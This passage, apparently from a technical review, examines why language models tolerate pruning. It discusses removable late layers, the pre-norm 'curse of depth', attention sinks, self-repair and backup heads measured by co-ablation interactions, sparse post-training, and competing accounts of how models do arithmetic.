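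The comparison is fairer for Wanda and SparseGPT because the hardware that Xu and colleagues used could not skip zeros. A sparse model therefore took as long to train as a full one, and training from scratch on 250 billion tokens took about as much machine time as the pruning route. The pruned models were still more accurate, by 0.9 and 1.2 points, which fits the earlier evidence that a fixed sparse mask is hard to train from random weights. But the differences are small, each result comes from a single run, and hardware that skipped zeros would let the models trained from scratch see about 450 billion tokens in the same machine time.

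Someone who already has a large model can ignore the compute used to train it. Xu and colleagues also pruned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with Minitron width. After retraining on 500 billion tokens, the pruned model had a perplexity of 7.01, compared with 8.15 for the small model trained from scratch on the same number of tokens. Pruning is therefore a sensible way to get a small model from an existing large one. But Meta's model had also been trained on far more data, so the result is not evidence that the extra weights were needed for training.

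## Why whole layers of language models can be removed

A network's design and training may leave some weights with little effect on its output, even when extra weights don't help training find a good solution. Whole layers of language models are a good test case because there is a specific account of how the usual design weakens the later layers, and researchers can change that design to see whether the layers become harder to remove.

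### Cutting layers out of finished models

In each layer of a language model, the attention and feedforward parts add their outputs to a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. If $x_\ell$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$ and $f_\ell$ is what the layer adds, then

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell)$$

Deleting a layer passes its input, $x_\ell$, to the next layer. The model still runs because every layer's input and output are lists of the same length.

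Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, reasoned that deleting $n$ neighbouring layers should do little harm if the stream points in nearly the same direction before and after them. They measured the angle between the two on the last token of each text sample:

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{x_\ell \cdot x_{\ell+n}}{\lVert x_\ell\rVert\,\lVert x_{\ell+n}\rVert}$$

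They removed the group of $n$ layers with the smallest average distance. For recovery training, they rounded the remaining weights to 4 bits and trained a small set of corrections on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

They tried this on seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. Accuracy stayed almost level until they had removed about half the layers of the Llama-2 models, 35% of Mistral-7B, 25% of Phi-2 or 20% of the Qwen models. It then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The smallest distances were usually between late layers, although the last layer changed the stream a great deal. Removing the layers just before the last one, without measuring distances, worked about as well, but only with recovery training. Without that training, the results were very bad.

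In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) scored each layer as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the stream before and after it. A low score means the layer barely changes the stream's direction. They deleted the lowest-scoring layers without retraining the models. With about a quarter of the layers gone, four models kept between 85% and 92% of their average score on 13 tests. Replacing the layers deleted from Llama-2-7B with small networks and retraining the model raised its average from 41.2 to 43.2, compared with 47.8 for the intact model.

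These results depend heavily on which test is used. When Men and colleagues removed 27% of the layers from a 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B, its MMLU score went from 43.17% to 43.35%, but its perplexity rose from 8.03 to 40.78. Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B's scores on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and on choosing sensible sentence endings (HellaSwag) fell as soon as they removed any layers.

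Gromov and colleagues suggested that training may fail to make proper use of the late layers, or that the early layers may store knowledge while the late ones do other work, such as reasoning. Only the first interpretation supports the training explanation.

### A growing stream and a fixed-size update

In 2025 Wenfang Sun and colleagues gave the name "curse of depth" to a proposed cause of the weak late layers. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, restate the argument, which starts from normalization. Most current language models rescale a copy of the stream to a standard size before each part of a layer reads it, an arrangement called pre-norm:

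$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F_\ell(\mathrm{LN}(x_\ell))$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}$ is the rescaling step and $F_\ell$ is the attention or feedforward part. The input to $F_\ell$ has the same size at every depth, so its output should too, unless training makes the weights of later layers larger. The stream itself is not rescaled between layers, so its variance grows as the outputs add up, and each new update is smaller relative to the stream.

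Suppose the stream starts with length 1 and every layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the stream has length $\sqrt{\ell}$ when it reaches layer $\ell$.

| Layer | Length of the stream before it | Angle by which it turns the stream | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 4 | 2 | 27° | 0.89 |
| 25 | 5 | 11° | 0.98 |
| 100 | 10 | 6° | 0.995 |

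The first ten layers turn the stream by 72°, while layers 91 to 100 turn it by only 18°. Deleting the group of layers with the smallest angle therefore removes late layers. Men and colleagues derive the same square-root growth for transformers with random starting weights. In trained models, *FoldGPT* (2024) measured a cosine similarity above 0.9 across most of the middle layers.

The derivatives follow the same pattern. Suppose the stream changes by 0.1 just before a layer. Normalization divides by the stream's length, so the layer's input changes by about 0.1 at layer 1 but only 0.01 at layer 100. The stream also carries the original change of 0.1 past the layer, so at layer 100 the change coming out is almost the same as the change going in. The layer's derivative is close to that of the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged, and the layer does little more than pass the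 stream along.

The 2025 theorem, which formalizes this argument, assumes that the stream's variance grows exponentially with depth. If updates are at right angles to the stream, exponential growth requires them to grow in proportion to it, so late layers would not be weak relative to the stream. Muhtar and colleagues describe the growth in real models as slower than exponential, which fits the simple arithmetic better.

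A small update can also matter a great deal. If two next tokens are almost equally likely, turning the stream by 6° may determine which one the model predicts. Measuring angles is therefore not enough to show that layers are idle.

### Slowing the growth

If the usual setup makes layers removable, a different setup should make them harder to remove without making the model worse. Wenfang Sun and colleagues proposed the most direct attempt at this, LayerNorm Scaling. As *IMU-1* (2026) describes it, the method multiplies the normalized input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, so that later layers add less to the stream and the stream's variance grows more slowly.

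It isn't obvious that this should help. If every update in the example shrinks by the same factor, the stream's length at layer 100 is about 2.5 instead of 10, but the update there has a length of only 0.1. The update therefore falls from 10% of the stream's length to 4%. Training would have to enlarge the later updates for the method to work as intended.

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that scaling did not improve three measures of how much models use their depth. With scaling, disturbing the later layers had less effect on the rest of the model, which suggests that computation had moved towards the earlier layers. Starting with fewer layers and adding more during training did increase the use of later layers, both with and without scaling, in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights. This is evidence that the way a model is trained affects how much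 the later layers contribute.

LayerNorm Scaling also performed poorly in very deep models. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), which introduces another way to control how layers add to the stream, models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models improved up to 256 layers and were worse at 512. Researchers are still looking for replacements. For example, *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) proves that its method gives lower output variance than LayerNorm Scaling under certain conditions.

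Muhtar and colleagues tried less direct changes, all of which they call forms of sparsity, using the word much more broadly than for the fraction of weights set to zero. They tested whether a layer was doing anything complicated by replacing it with the linear function that best imitated it. If the replacement raised the loss by more than 10%, they counted the layer as useful. The score is the fraction of layers that counted as useful, so a score of 0.75 in a 16-layer model means 12 layers did.

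| Change to the training setup | Perplexity | Share of useful layers |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay raised from 0 to 0.1 | 15.63 to 14.83 | 0.75 to 0.81 |
| Weight decay raised from 0.1 to 1.0 | 14.83 to 15.55 | 0.81 to 0.69 |
| Passages lengthened from 256 to 2,048 tokens | 18.51 to 14.51 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| Passages lengthened from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens | 14.51 to 16.30 | 0.81 to 0.75 |
| Attention heads share part of their calculation in groups of 16 | 14.52 to 14.47 | 0.81 to 0.87 |
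| One feedforward network replaced by 64 experts, 8 active | 14.52 to 13.82 | 0.81 to 0.94 |

Every change in the table reduced the variance at the end of the stream. Moderate changes improved both the perplexity and the share of useful layers, as the training explanation predicts. But strong weight decay (which pulls all weights towards zero during training) and very long passages reduced the variance further and made both results worse, so lower variance is not enough to make layers useful.

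The gains are also small. A rise from 0.75 to 0.81 is one extra layer out of 16. The largest gain came from using experts, in a model that had 7 billion weights but used only about 1 billion for each token.

In a 32-layer model with 1.2 billion weights, about 17 layers passed the test under the ordinary setup. With longer passages, weight decay, shared attention calculations and experts, about 24 passed, and average accuracy on two benchmarks rose by 4.6 points. The score measures how much complicated work a layer does, which is related to whether the layer can be removed but isn't the same thing. A layer that makes an important linear change can fail the test and still be impossible to delete.

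### Moving the normalization

The original transformer normalized the stream itself after each addition, an arrangement called post-norm:

$$x_{\ell+1} = \mathrm{LN}(x_\ell + F_\ell(x_\ell))$$

The stream then can't grow, but deep models of this kind are hard to train. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) attributes this to vanishing gradients. If $x_\ell$ and $F_\ell(x_\ell)$ are unrelated and about equally large, their sum is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as either. Normalization divides the sum by $\sqrt{2}$ and does the same to the gradient passing back along the stream. After 64 such steps, the gradient is about one four-billionth of its original size, so the early layers hardly learn.

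Their design, KEEL, gives the stream a much larger share of the sum:

$$x_{\ell+1} = \mathrm{LN}(\alpha x_\ell + F_\ell(\mathrm{LN}(x_\ell)))$$

Here $\alpha$ is set to the total number of steps $L$, counting each attention or feedforward part as one step. Each step then multiplies the gradient by about $L/\sqrt{L^2+1}$. With 512 steps, the gradient shrinks by only about 0.1% in total.

Chen and Wei trained 512-step models with 3 billion weights on 250 billion tokens, at three peak learning rates. KEEL averaged 50.5, 52.7 and 55.5 on 14 benchmarks, while pre-norm models trained at the same rates averaged 49.5, 49.4 and 52.3. At the lowest rate, the pre-norm model had a slightly lower training loss but did worse on the benchmarks.

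They also trained a KEEL model and a pre-norm model on the same 250 billion tokens, then removed one layer at a time with no recovery training. Except for the first few layers, removing an early layer raised perplexity more in the KEEL model than in the pre-norm model, so the KEEL model had fewer layers that could be removed with little harm. KEEL models also did better on benchmarks at every learning rate tried. Among these interventions, this is the best evidence for the training explanation, because it measures the effect of removing layers directly and changes the design without adding data.

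It is weaker support for the curse of depth. Apart from the first few layers, which every model needed, removing a deeper layer did more damage in both models, and also in Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, two widely used models with 80 layers each. By this measure, the easiest layers to remove come early, whereas the curse of depth predicts that early layers are the strongest.

The size of KEEL's updates is also hard to reconcile with the simple account. With $\alpha = 512$, each update starts training at about 1/512 of the length of the stream it joins, whereas in the pre-norm arithmetic the 512th update is still about 1/23 of the stream's length. If a small update were enough to make a layer removable, KEEL's layers should be easier to remove. Training can enlarge the updates, so this doesn't refute the account, but KEEL's advantage may come from how well gradients reach each layer.

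### Early layers or late ones

Studies disagree about which layers can be removed mostly because they use different measures. Chen and Wei measured perplexity straight after deletion, while the claim that late layers are expendable rests largely on multiple-choice tests, often after recovery training. The two kinds of evidence are more consistent than they first appear. Gromov and colleagues also found that removing the last layers quickly raised the loss when they skipped recovery training. Men and colleagues found that deleting layers from the end backwards preserved MMLU scores well but gave relatively poor perplexity.

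In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), Sok, Yeom and colleagues deleted a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, working backwards from the second-to-last. Perplexity rose from 7.71 to more than 1,200, so the model could barely predict text, yet its MMLU accuracy fell only from 65.3% to 52.3%.

Methods that rank layers differently remove different layers. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of removing 7 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Shortened LLaMA, an older method that tests the effect of removing layers, deleted layers 8 to 12, 25 and 26. The paper's own method, which looks for similar streams, deleted layer 10 and layers 22 to 27. The model pruned with the older method had lower average perplexity on three collections of text (18.6 against 42.0), but lower accuracy on nine tests (49.4% against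 57.2%).

Late layers therefore seem to help turn the stream into good predictions of the next token, so they are not idle in the sense used here. A test with a few possible answers needs little of that help. A short period of recovery training brings the loss most of the way back, so the remaining layers can evidently learn to do much of what the removed layers did. This resembles duplication, except that the remaining layers take over only after their weights have adjusted.

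### Similar streams in different models

The pattern of similarity also varies between models, even when they all use a residual stream. Yun and colleagues recorded the stream entering each layer of five models on the same 128 passages, then compared every pair of layers within each model. In Llama-3.1-8B, similarity fell quickly as the layers got farther apart, and it averaged about 0.45 over all pairs. In Qwen3-14B, even distant layers received similar streams, and the average was about 0.64. OLMo and Mistral resembled Llama, and the smaller Qwen3-8B resembled Qwen3-14B.

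The best layers to delete were therefore in different places. Their method removed layers 3, 11, 20 and 29 to 32 from Qwen3-8B, which raised WikiText perplexity from 9.7 to 22.2. Removing the same number of layers with the method of Men and colleagues raised it to 231. A general tendency for streams to grow cannot by itself explain why two families of models differ. Yun and colleagues suggest that normalization, the ratio of depth to width and the training recipe may all contribute. Separating their effects would require training models that differ in one respect at a time.

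Layers with similar streams may still do different jobs. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (Moumen, Sun and Woodland, 2026) studied systems that feed recorded speech into an existing language model. Fine-tuning the Qwen2.5-7B model inside one system made the streams around its removable layers more alike, with the average angular distance falling from 0.35 to 0.32. Yet only 17.9% of the layers could then be removed without increasing word errors by a quarter or more, compared with 28.6% before fine-tuning.

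The same experiments suggest that the original training largely determines which layers are removable. Text and speech produced almost the same pattern of distances. When Moumen and colleagues removed 32.1% of the layers, translation scores were the same whether they had chosen those layers for speech recognition or for translation. If the surplus depended only on how much capacity a task needs, we wouldn't particularly expect such different tasks to have the same removable layers. But recovery training was essential throughout, so the removed layers had been contributing something.

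### Attention heads that look at the first token

Sok and colleagues link removable layers to a pattern in individual attention heads. For each token, a head distributes its attention over that token and the earlier ones. The weights must add up to 1, even if nothing in the text is relevant to the head. Many heads therefore put most of their attention on a marker that starts every text and has no meaning of its own. Researchers call this an attention sink.

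A head's sink score is the average share of its attention that goes to this first marker. In Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, removing any single high-scoring head hardly changed accuracy on MMLU, while removing a low-scoring one sometimes changed it more. High scores were concentrated in the later layers. Sok and colleagues conclude that high-scoring heads are dumping grounds for unneeded attention, and that this explains why late layers can be removed. They acknowledge that their evidence is a correlation and that they have no theory of why these heads are concentrated there.

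Removing many heads at once works less well. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, removing the heads with the highest sink scores lowered Qwen3-4B's MMLU accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.0%, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 86.1% to 31.7%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same problems fell much less, from 49.1% to 44.5%. Two other ways of choosing what to remove lowered mathematics accuracy even more in both models, so a high sink score does identify relatively expendable heads. However, Sok and colleagues computed the scores on MMLU questions, and a head that does little on those questions may matter for other tasks, just as the experts that looked useless on web text proved essential for code.

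Two kinds of head can have the same average score. A head with a score of 0.9 might give 90% of its attention to the first marker on every token and contribute almost nothing. Or it might give all its attention to the marker on nine tokens out of ten, which in effect switches it off, and do something useful on the tenth. The loss in mathematics suggests that at least some heads in Qwen3-4B are of the second kind. The marker also matters, since earlier work that Sok and colleagues cite found that models trained with it get considerably worse if it is left out.

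Changing how attention weights are computed would test whether heads are removable because their attention must add up to 1. With a constant added to the denominator, a head can give almost no attention to anything, so it no longer needs a sink. If models trained this way had fewer removable heads, the usual rule would be part of the cause. If just as many heads stayed inactive, the sinks would only be a sign that those heads contribute little. Sok and colleagues mention this alternative but have not tested it.

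## The view that networks contain overlapping mechanisms

Removing one attention head often does little harm even when removing many does a lot, as happened with Qwen3-4B's mathematics scores. If the heads had no function, removing many of them would also do no harm. The overlapping-mechanisms explanation accounts for this pattern, because a part can be removed safely only while other parts can perform the same function.

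### Heads that are expendable one at a time

In 2019, Michel, Levy and Neubig published an early study of pruning attention heads, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* They removed heads one at a time from a model that translated English into French. Its encoder, which reads the English sentence, had 96 heads. Removing a head changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount in only eight cases, and in four of those the quality improved. They then removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, starting with those they estimated to be least important. Quality changed little until about 20% of the heads were gone, then fell sharply.

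Many heads were therefore expendable individually but not together. Overlapping mechanisms would produce this pattern, but so would many losses that were each too small to detect.

In the same year, Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model, and its score fell by only 0.15 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale for translation quality. They kept training the model while a penalty switched heads off, so the remaining heads could adapt. After that training, ten heads were evidently enough for the task, but the other 38 may have been contributing before it.

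When a head is deleted, other parts of the model change what they do and make up for some of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024) suggest in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that this is one reason single heads are so easy to remove.

### Compensation after a deletion

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, so researchers can calculate how much each component directly adds to a token's logit. Deleting the component should lower the logit by at least that amount, and by more if later layers also depended on its output.

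In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the logit often fell by much less. They tested a model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about the sport that an athlete plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the token's logit, and some feedforward layers that had been lowering the logit lowered it less. For the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

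Earlier work on GPT-2 small suggested that backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They also found the effect puzzling, because components aren't deleted in normal use and protecting against deletion seems to waste weights. They speculate that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would make backups useful during training.

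Rushing and Nanda repeated the measurements with single heads and a million tokens of ordinary text. Self-repair appeared in many later heads across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Deleting a head sometimes improved the prediction.

### Cancelled contributions

Self-repair can occur without a second mechanism taking over the deleted component's job. Suppose an early component raises the correct token's logit by 1, and a later component responds by lowering it by 0.7. Deleting the early component also removes the response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Most of the loss seems to have been repaired because the later component was already cancelling most of the early component's contribution.

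Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave like the later component. When they removed one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of the head's direct contribution in over 40% of the cases where that contribution was largest. They also found that some repair is purely arithmetical. The model rescales the stream before computing the logits, and deleting a head usually makes the stream vector shorter, so rescaling enlarges what is left. They attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this, but call the figure only a rough guide.

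*Copy Suppression* (2023) studied GPT-2 small with the three main heads for the name-choosing task removed. Two later heads that normally make the predicted name less likely explained 39% of the self-repair, the model's compensation for the missing heads.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* tried to distinguish a backup from a cancelled contribution by weakening a signal in steps instead of deleting it. A backup that switches on after a loss should do nothing at first, then respond as the signal weakens further. The tests used four language models judging whether statements were true or false. Of 81 components downstream of the signal, 68 changed in proportion to it, and 52 of those opposed it. This is consistent with opposition that existed before the signal was weakened, although the main evidence comes from a single task.

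Whole layers can oppose each other in a similar way. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, studied seven families of models with nothing deleted. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of what the layer before it had added. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it. Deleting a layer should therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction, which may be another reason single layers are easy to cut.

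Cancellation explains only part of the repair. *Copy Suppression* reports that the other heads in the name task repair the loss through a qualitatively different mechanism. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates reduced suppression from other kinds of repair in GPT-2 XL. After ten heads were removed, the two together restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from components other than the known suppressing heads. With twenty or more heads removed, these components contributed at least twice as much as reduced suppression did. Genuine backups may therefore matter most when many components are missing, as they are after pruning. But these components include everything that is not a known suppressor, so some of their contribution may also be reduced opposition.

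### The interaction between two deletions

To find out whether two parts, A and B, back each other up, researchers can delete each one separately and then both together. The interaction is the extra damage from the joint deletion:

$$I = L_{\text{neither}} - L_{\text{no A}} - L_{\text{no B}} + L_{\text{intact}}$$

Here $L_{\text{neither}}$ is the loss with both parts deleted. The table gives three invented cases.

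| Relation between A and B | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each can do the other's job | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.03 | 3.10 | 1.05 |
| Nearly idle | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.03 | 2.05 | 0 |
| B only processes A's output | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | −0.50 |

Deleting A or B alone has the same effect in the first two rows, so only deleting both distinguishes a duplicated part from an idle one. In the last row, B has no input once A is deleted, so deleting B too does no further damage.

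The cross terms that Le Cun and colleagues left out of Optimal Brain Damage are interactions of this kind. Under their approximation, the interaction between deleting weights $i$ and $j$ is $h_{ij}w_iw_j$. For the earlier pair of units with output weights of 0.5, this gives 0.25, which equals the difference between the loss from deleting both and the sum of their saliencies.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* applied the test to the name task in GPT-2 small. In the intact model, the correct name led by 2.57 logits. Removing the three main heads reduced the lead only to 2.29, because the direct contribution of the eight backups roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each group separately. Holding the backups' outputs at their original values after removing the main heads reduced the lead by a further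 0.57. This is probably the clearest known case of overlapping mechanisms in a language model, though it covers one narrow task in a small model.

The same work proves that some backups cannot be found by testing one component at a time. A completely dormant backup contributes nothing while the main component works, so in the intact network it can look the same as a useless part. Evidence that a component is idle therefore applies only to the network in which it was tested, and the component may become active as pruning removes other parts.

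When removing two parts together does less damage than the sum of the separate removals, the parts may be redundant, or they may form a chain like the one in the table's last row. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) treats such a result as a sign of redundancy. In AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model, removing certain attention heads and feedforward neurons together did about 24% less damage than the sum of the separate removals, but this does not establish that either part can replace the other. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) tested 36 pairs, each made up of one of the name task's S-inhibition heads, which help rule out the repeated name, and an earlier head that supplies it with information. In all 36 pairs, each head mattered less once the other was gone.

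Overlap and cooperation can also partly offset each other in a single score, so *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measures them separately. Among ten heads in GPT-2, overlap was strongest between those that detect repeated words and those that continue repeated sequences, which suggests that either group can supply the same information.

The evidence about the backups themselves also conflicts. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that four backup heads had almost the same effect whether or not the main heads were there, while *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that the backups became much more important without them. The way the researchers removed the heads may explain the difference. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* points out that setting an output to zero, to its average or to its value on another prompt can disturb the network by quite different amounts.

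### Compounding errors

Two parts can also produce a large interaction when they do unrelated jobs and neither could replace the other. Suppose deleting A shifts the residual stream by a length of 1, and deleting B shifts it by a length of 1 at right angles to the first shift. If the later layers still work after any shift up to 1.2, either deletion alone is harmless. Deleting both shifts the stream by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, and the later layers fail.

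Errors can also grow as they pass through the network. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how removing early heads causes later heads that depend on them to fail. Rushing and Nanda add that deleting part of a network may put it in a state that no real input could produce, where its behaviour is hard to predict.

One way to check for compounding errors is to replace the deletion of a block with a disturbance of the same size, in the same position, that is unrelated to what the block computed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) did this in an image network and found that compensation depended on the block's content, not just on how strongly the deletion disturbed the network.

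*Conditional Co-Ablation* includes a similar check. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, it selected the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, in damage to the task and in how much they changed the model's output. With the matched sets removed, a backup ranked above a non-backup only 40% of the time, compared with 94% with the main heads removed. Compounding errors would not depend so much on which heads were removed.

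Such checks are hard to extend to whole networks. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form more than 520,000 pairs, and if three heads perform the same function, their interaction may not appear until all three are removed.

### Making attention sparse after training

If many parts share a job, further training might concentrate it in a few of them. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) tried this on attention edges, the links that carry information from one token to another within one head. Ordinary attention gives every earlier token at least a tiny weight, so no edge is completely closed.

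Draye and colleagues gave every edge a gate, $A_{ij}$, that is either open (1) or closed (0), and multiplied the usual attention weight by it. The gate opens with probability $\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)$, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the lists of numbers from which the head already computes its attention between tokens $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. They then trained the model to use as few edges as possible without exceeding a chosen prediction loss $\tau$:

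$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau$$

The sum is the expected number of open gates over all layers, and $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. The training procedure automatically gives more priority to closing gates when the loss is below $\tau$ and to improving predictions when it is above $\tau$. A further term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.

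| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Edges still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. OLMo-7B's loss rose from 2.25 to 2.29, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 9.5 to 9.9. The model kept most of its performance on a range of standard tests.

The researchers then looked for circuits, the smallest sets of components that account for at least 90% of a model's preference for a correct answer over a wrong one. The circuit for copying a sequence of letters had 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and nine in the sparse version. In the single-task tests on both models, circuits in the sparse versions had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. In one analysis of how GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse version carried most of the influence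 from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

Draye and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in attention is redundant. The share of closed edges is weak evidence for overlap, because most of those edges may have been idle, as attention sinks suggest. The circuits are better evidence, since they include only the edges needed to reach the 90% threshold. But the researchers ranked components by replacing them one at a time, which underestimates the importance of backup components and may make the original model's circuits look larger than they are. The sparse models also keep all their weights, so the experiment does not measure how many weights could be removed.

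It is also unclear whether this training exposes a small mechanism that was already there or builds a new one. Draye and colleagues describe the model as reorganizing its connections. They also note that limiting a finished model to a fixed number of edges per token, without further training, breaks its performance, so the original model apparently relied on the dispersed edges. But the heads that remained in the copying circuit followed a pattern already well known from ordinary models, in which each token attends to an earlier one at a fixed distance. Running the original weights with the sparse model's gates would help settle the question, because if the small circuit still worked, it must have existed before the extra training.

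In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models from scratch with nearly all their weights held at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the models to isolate the circuits for simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss, and many of their neurons stood for recognizable concepts. Sparser weights made the models less capable, and the researchers struggled to keep models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

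Most of these models never had a dense version, so they can show that a small, simple mechanism can do the task, but not what an ordinary network contains. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly places both kinds of sparse training among methods that design networks to be interpretable, and treats circuit discovery methods separately.

### Arithmetic as many partial rules

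The overlapping parts could be different heuristics that usually agree, rather than copies. This would fit the finding that many removable experts in mixture-of-experts models are not alike. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed case for this, based on how four language models answer short problems such as 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for the final part of the calculation.

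Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active in subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded to an even operand or to a particular remainder. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern. They concluded that the model does arithmetic with many rules rather than a single procedure, and that each rule adds a little to the correct answer's logit until their combined effect determines the output.

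An invented example shows how such rules could overlap. Suppose four rules support the answer to 226 − 68, which is 158:

- The answer lies between 150 and 180.
- The answer lies between 140 and 165.
- The answer ends in 8.
- The answer leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4.

Only 158 satisfies all four rules. It is still the only answer if either the first or the last rule is removed, but if both are removed, 148 also fits and the model has to guess. The first and last rules are completely different, yet each can make up for the loss of the other on this problem, so they would produce a positive interaction.

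Later research has not settled whether this account is right. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer, and describes this process as more structured than a set of heuristics. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier work into studies that find algorithms and studies that find heuristics, and *The Shape of Addition* (2026) still calls the mechanisms "debated". *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* says that the same model may contain both heuristics and exact computation.

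### One algorithm at several frequencies

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that three language models add numbers with a single algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues also studied one of the three, GPT-J. The models represent each number partly as positions on circles, like the hand of a clock, that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add two numbers, the model combines their angles. When the researchers removed this representation of a number from GPT-J, its addition got worse by about as much as when they removed everything the model had stored about the number at that point.

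The algorithm is easiest to follow in small networks that learn modular addition, where counting starts again after a fixed number. With the seven numbers from 0 to 6, for instance, 5 + 4 gives 2. Nanda and colleagues described in 2023 how such networks can do this with angles. For numbers that wrap around after $p$ values, an idealized version gives each possible answer $c$ to $a+b$ the score

$$\text{score}(c) = s\sum_{k}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

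Each $k$ is a frequency, which is how many times the hand goes round as the number runs from 0 to $p$, and $s$ scales the scores. At the correct answer the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every cosine reaches its maximum of 1. The network runs the same calculation at several frequencies and adds up the results.

With $p = 7$, $s = 4$ and frequencies 1, 2 and 3, removing frequencies has the following effect.

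| Frequencies left | Lead of the correct answer over the next best | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 14.0 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Any two | 6.4 | 0.004 | 100% |
| Any one | 1.5 | 0.378 | 100% |

Two-thirds of this network can be removed without causing any wrong answers. Removing one frequency raises the loss by 0.004, while removing two raises it by 0.378, so the interaction between them is about 0.37. By both measures the network has overlapping parts, but they all run the same exact algorithm.

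We therefore can't infer from prunability, or even from a positive interaction, that a network is a collection of heuristics. We can't infer it from the patterns of individual neurons either. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 could implement one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules, or its response could be derived from the circle that repeats every ten numbers. Even in modular addition, other researchers have found a different algorithm in some networks, so we can't assume that every network trained on the same task works in the same way.

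### Evidence for different heuristics

A better test is to check which inputs the network handles worse after a deletion. In the modular-addition formula, the correct answer's lead over the others does not depend on the numbers being added, so deleting a frequency shrinks that lead equally for all inputs. Deleting a heuristic should mainly affect the inputs to which it applies.

Nikankin and colleagues found such a difference. They switched off all the neurons of one type, such as those that respond to a particular range. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that matched the rule, and by less on average on problems that did not. They explain that some matching problems were still solved because other rules supported the correct answer and because some neurons did not respond to every problem that fitted their pattern. This is evidence for heuristics,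 although a network that used circles of different sizes might also fail unevenly if one circle were missing.

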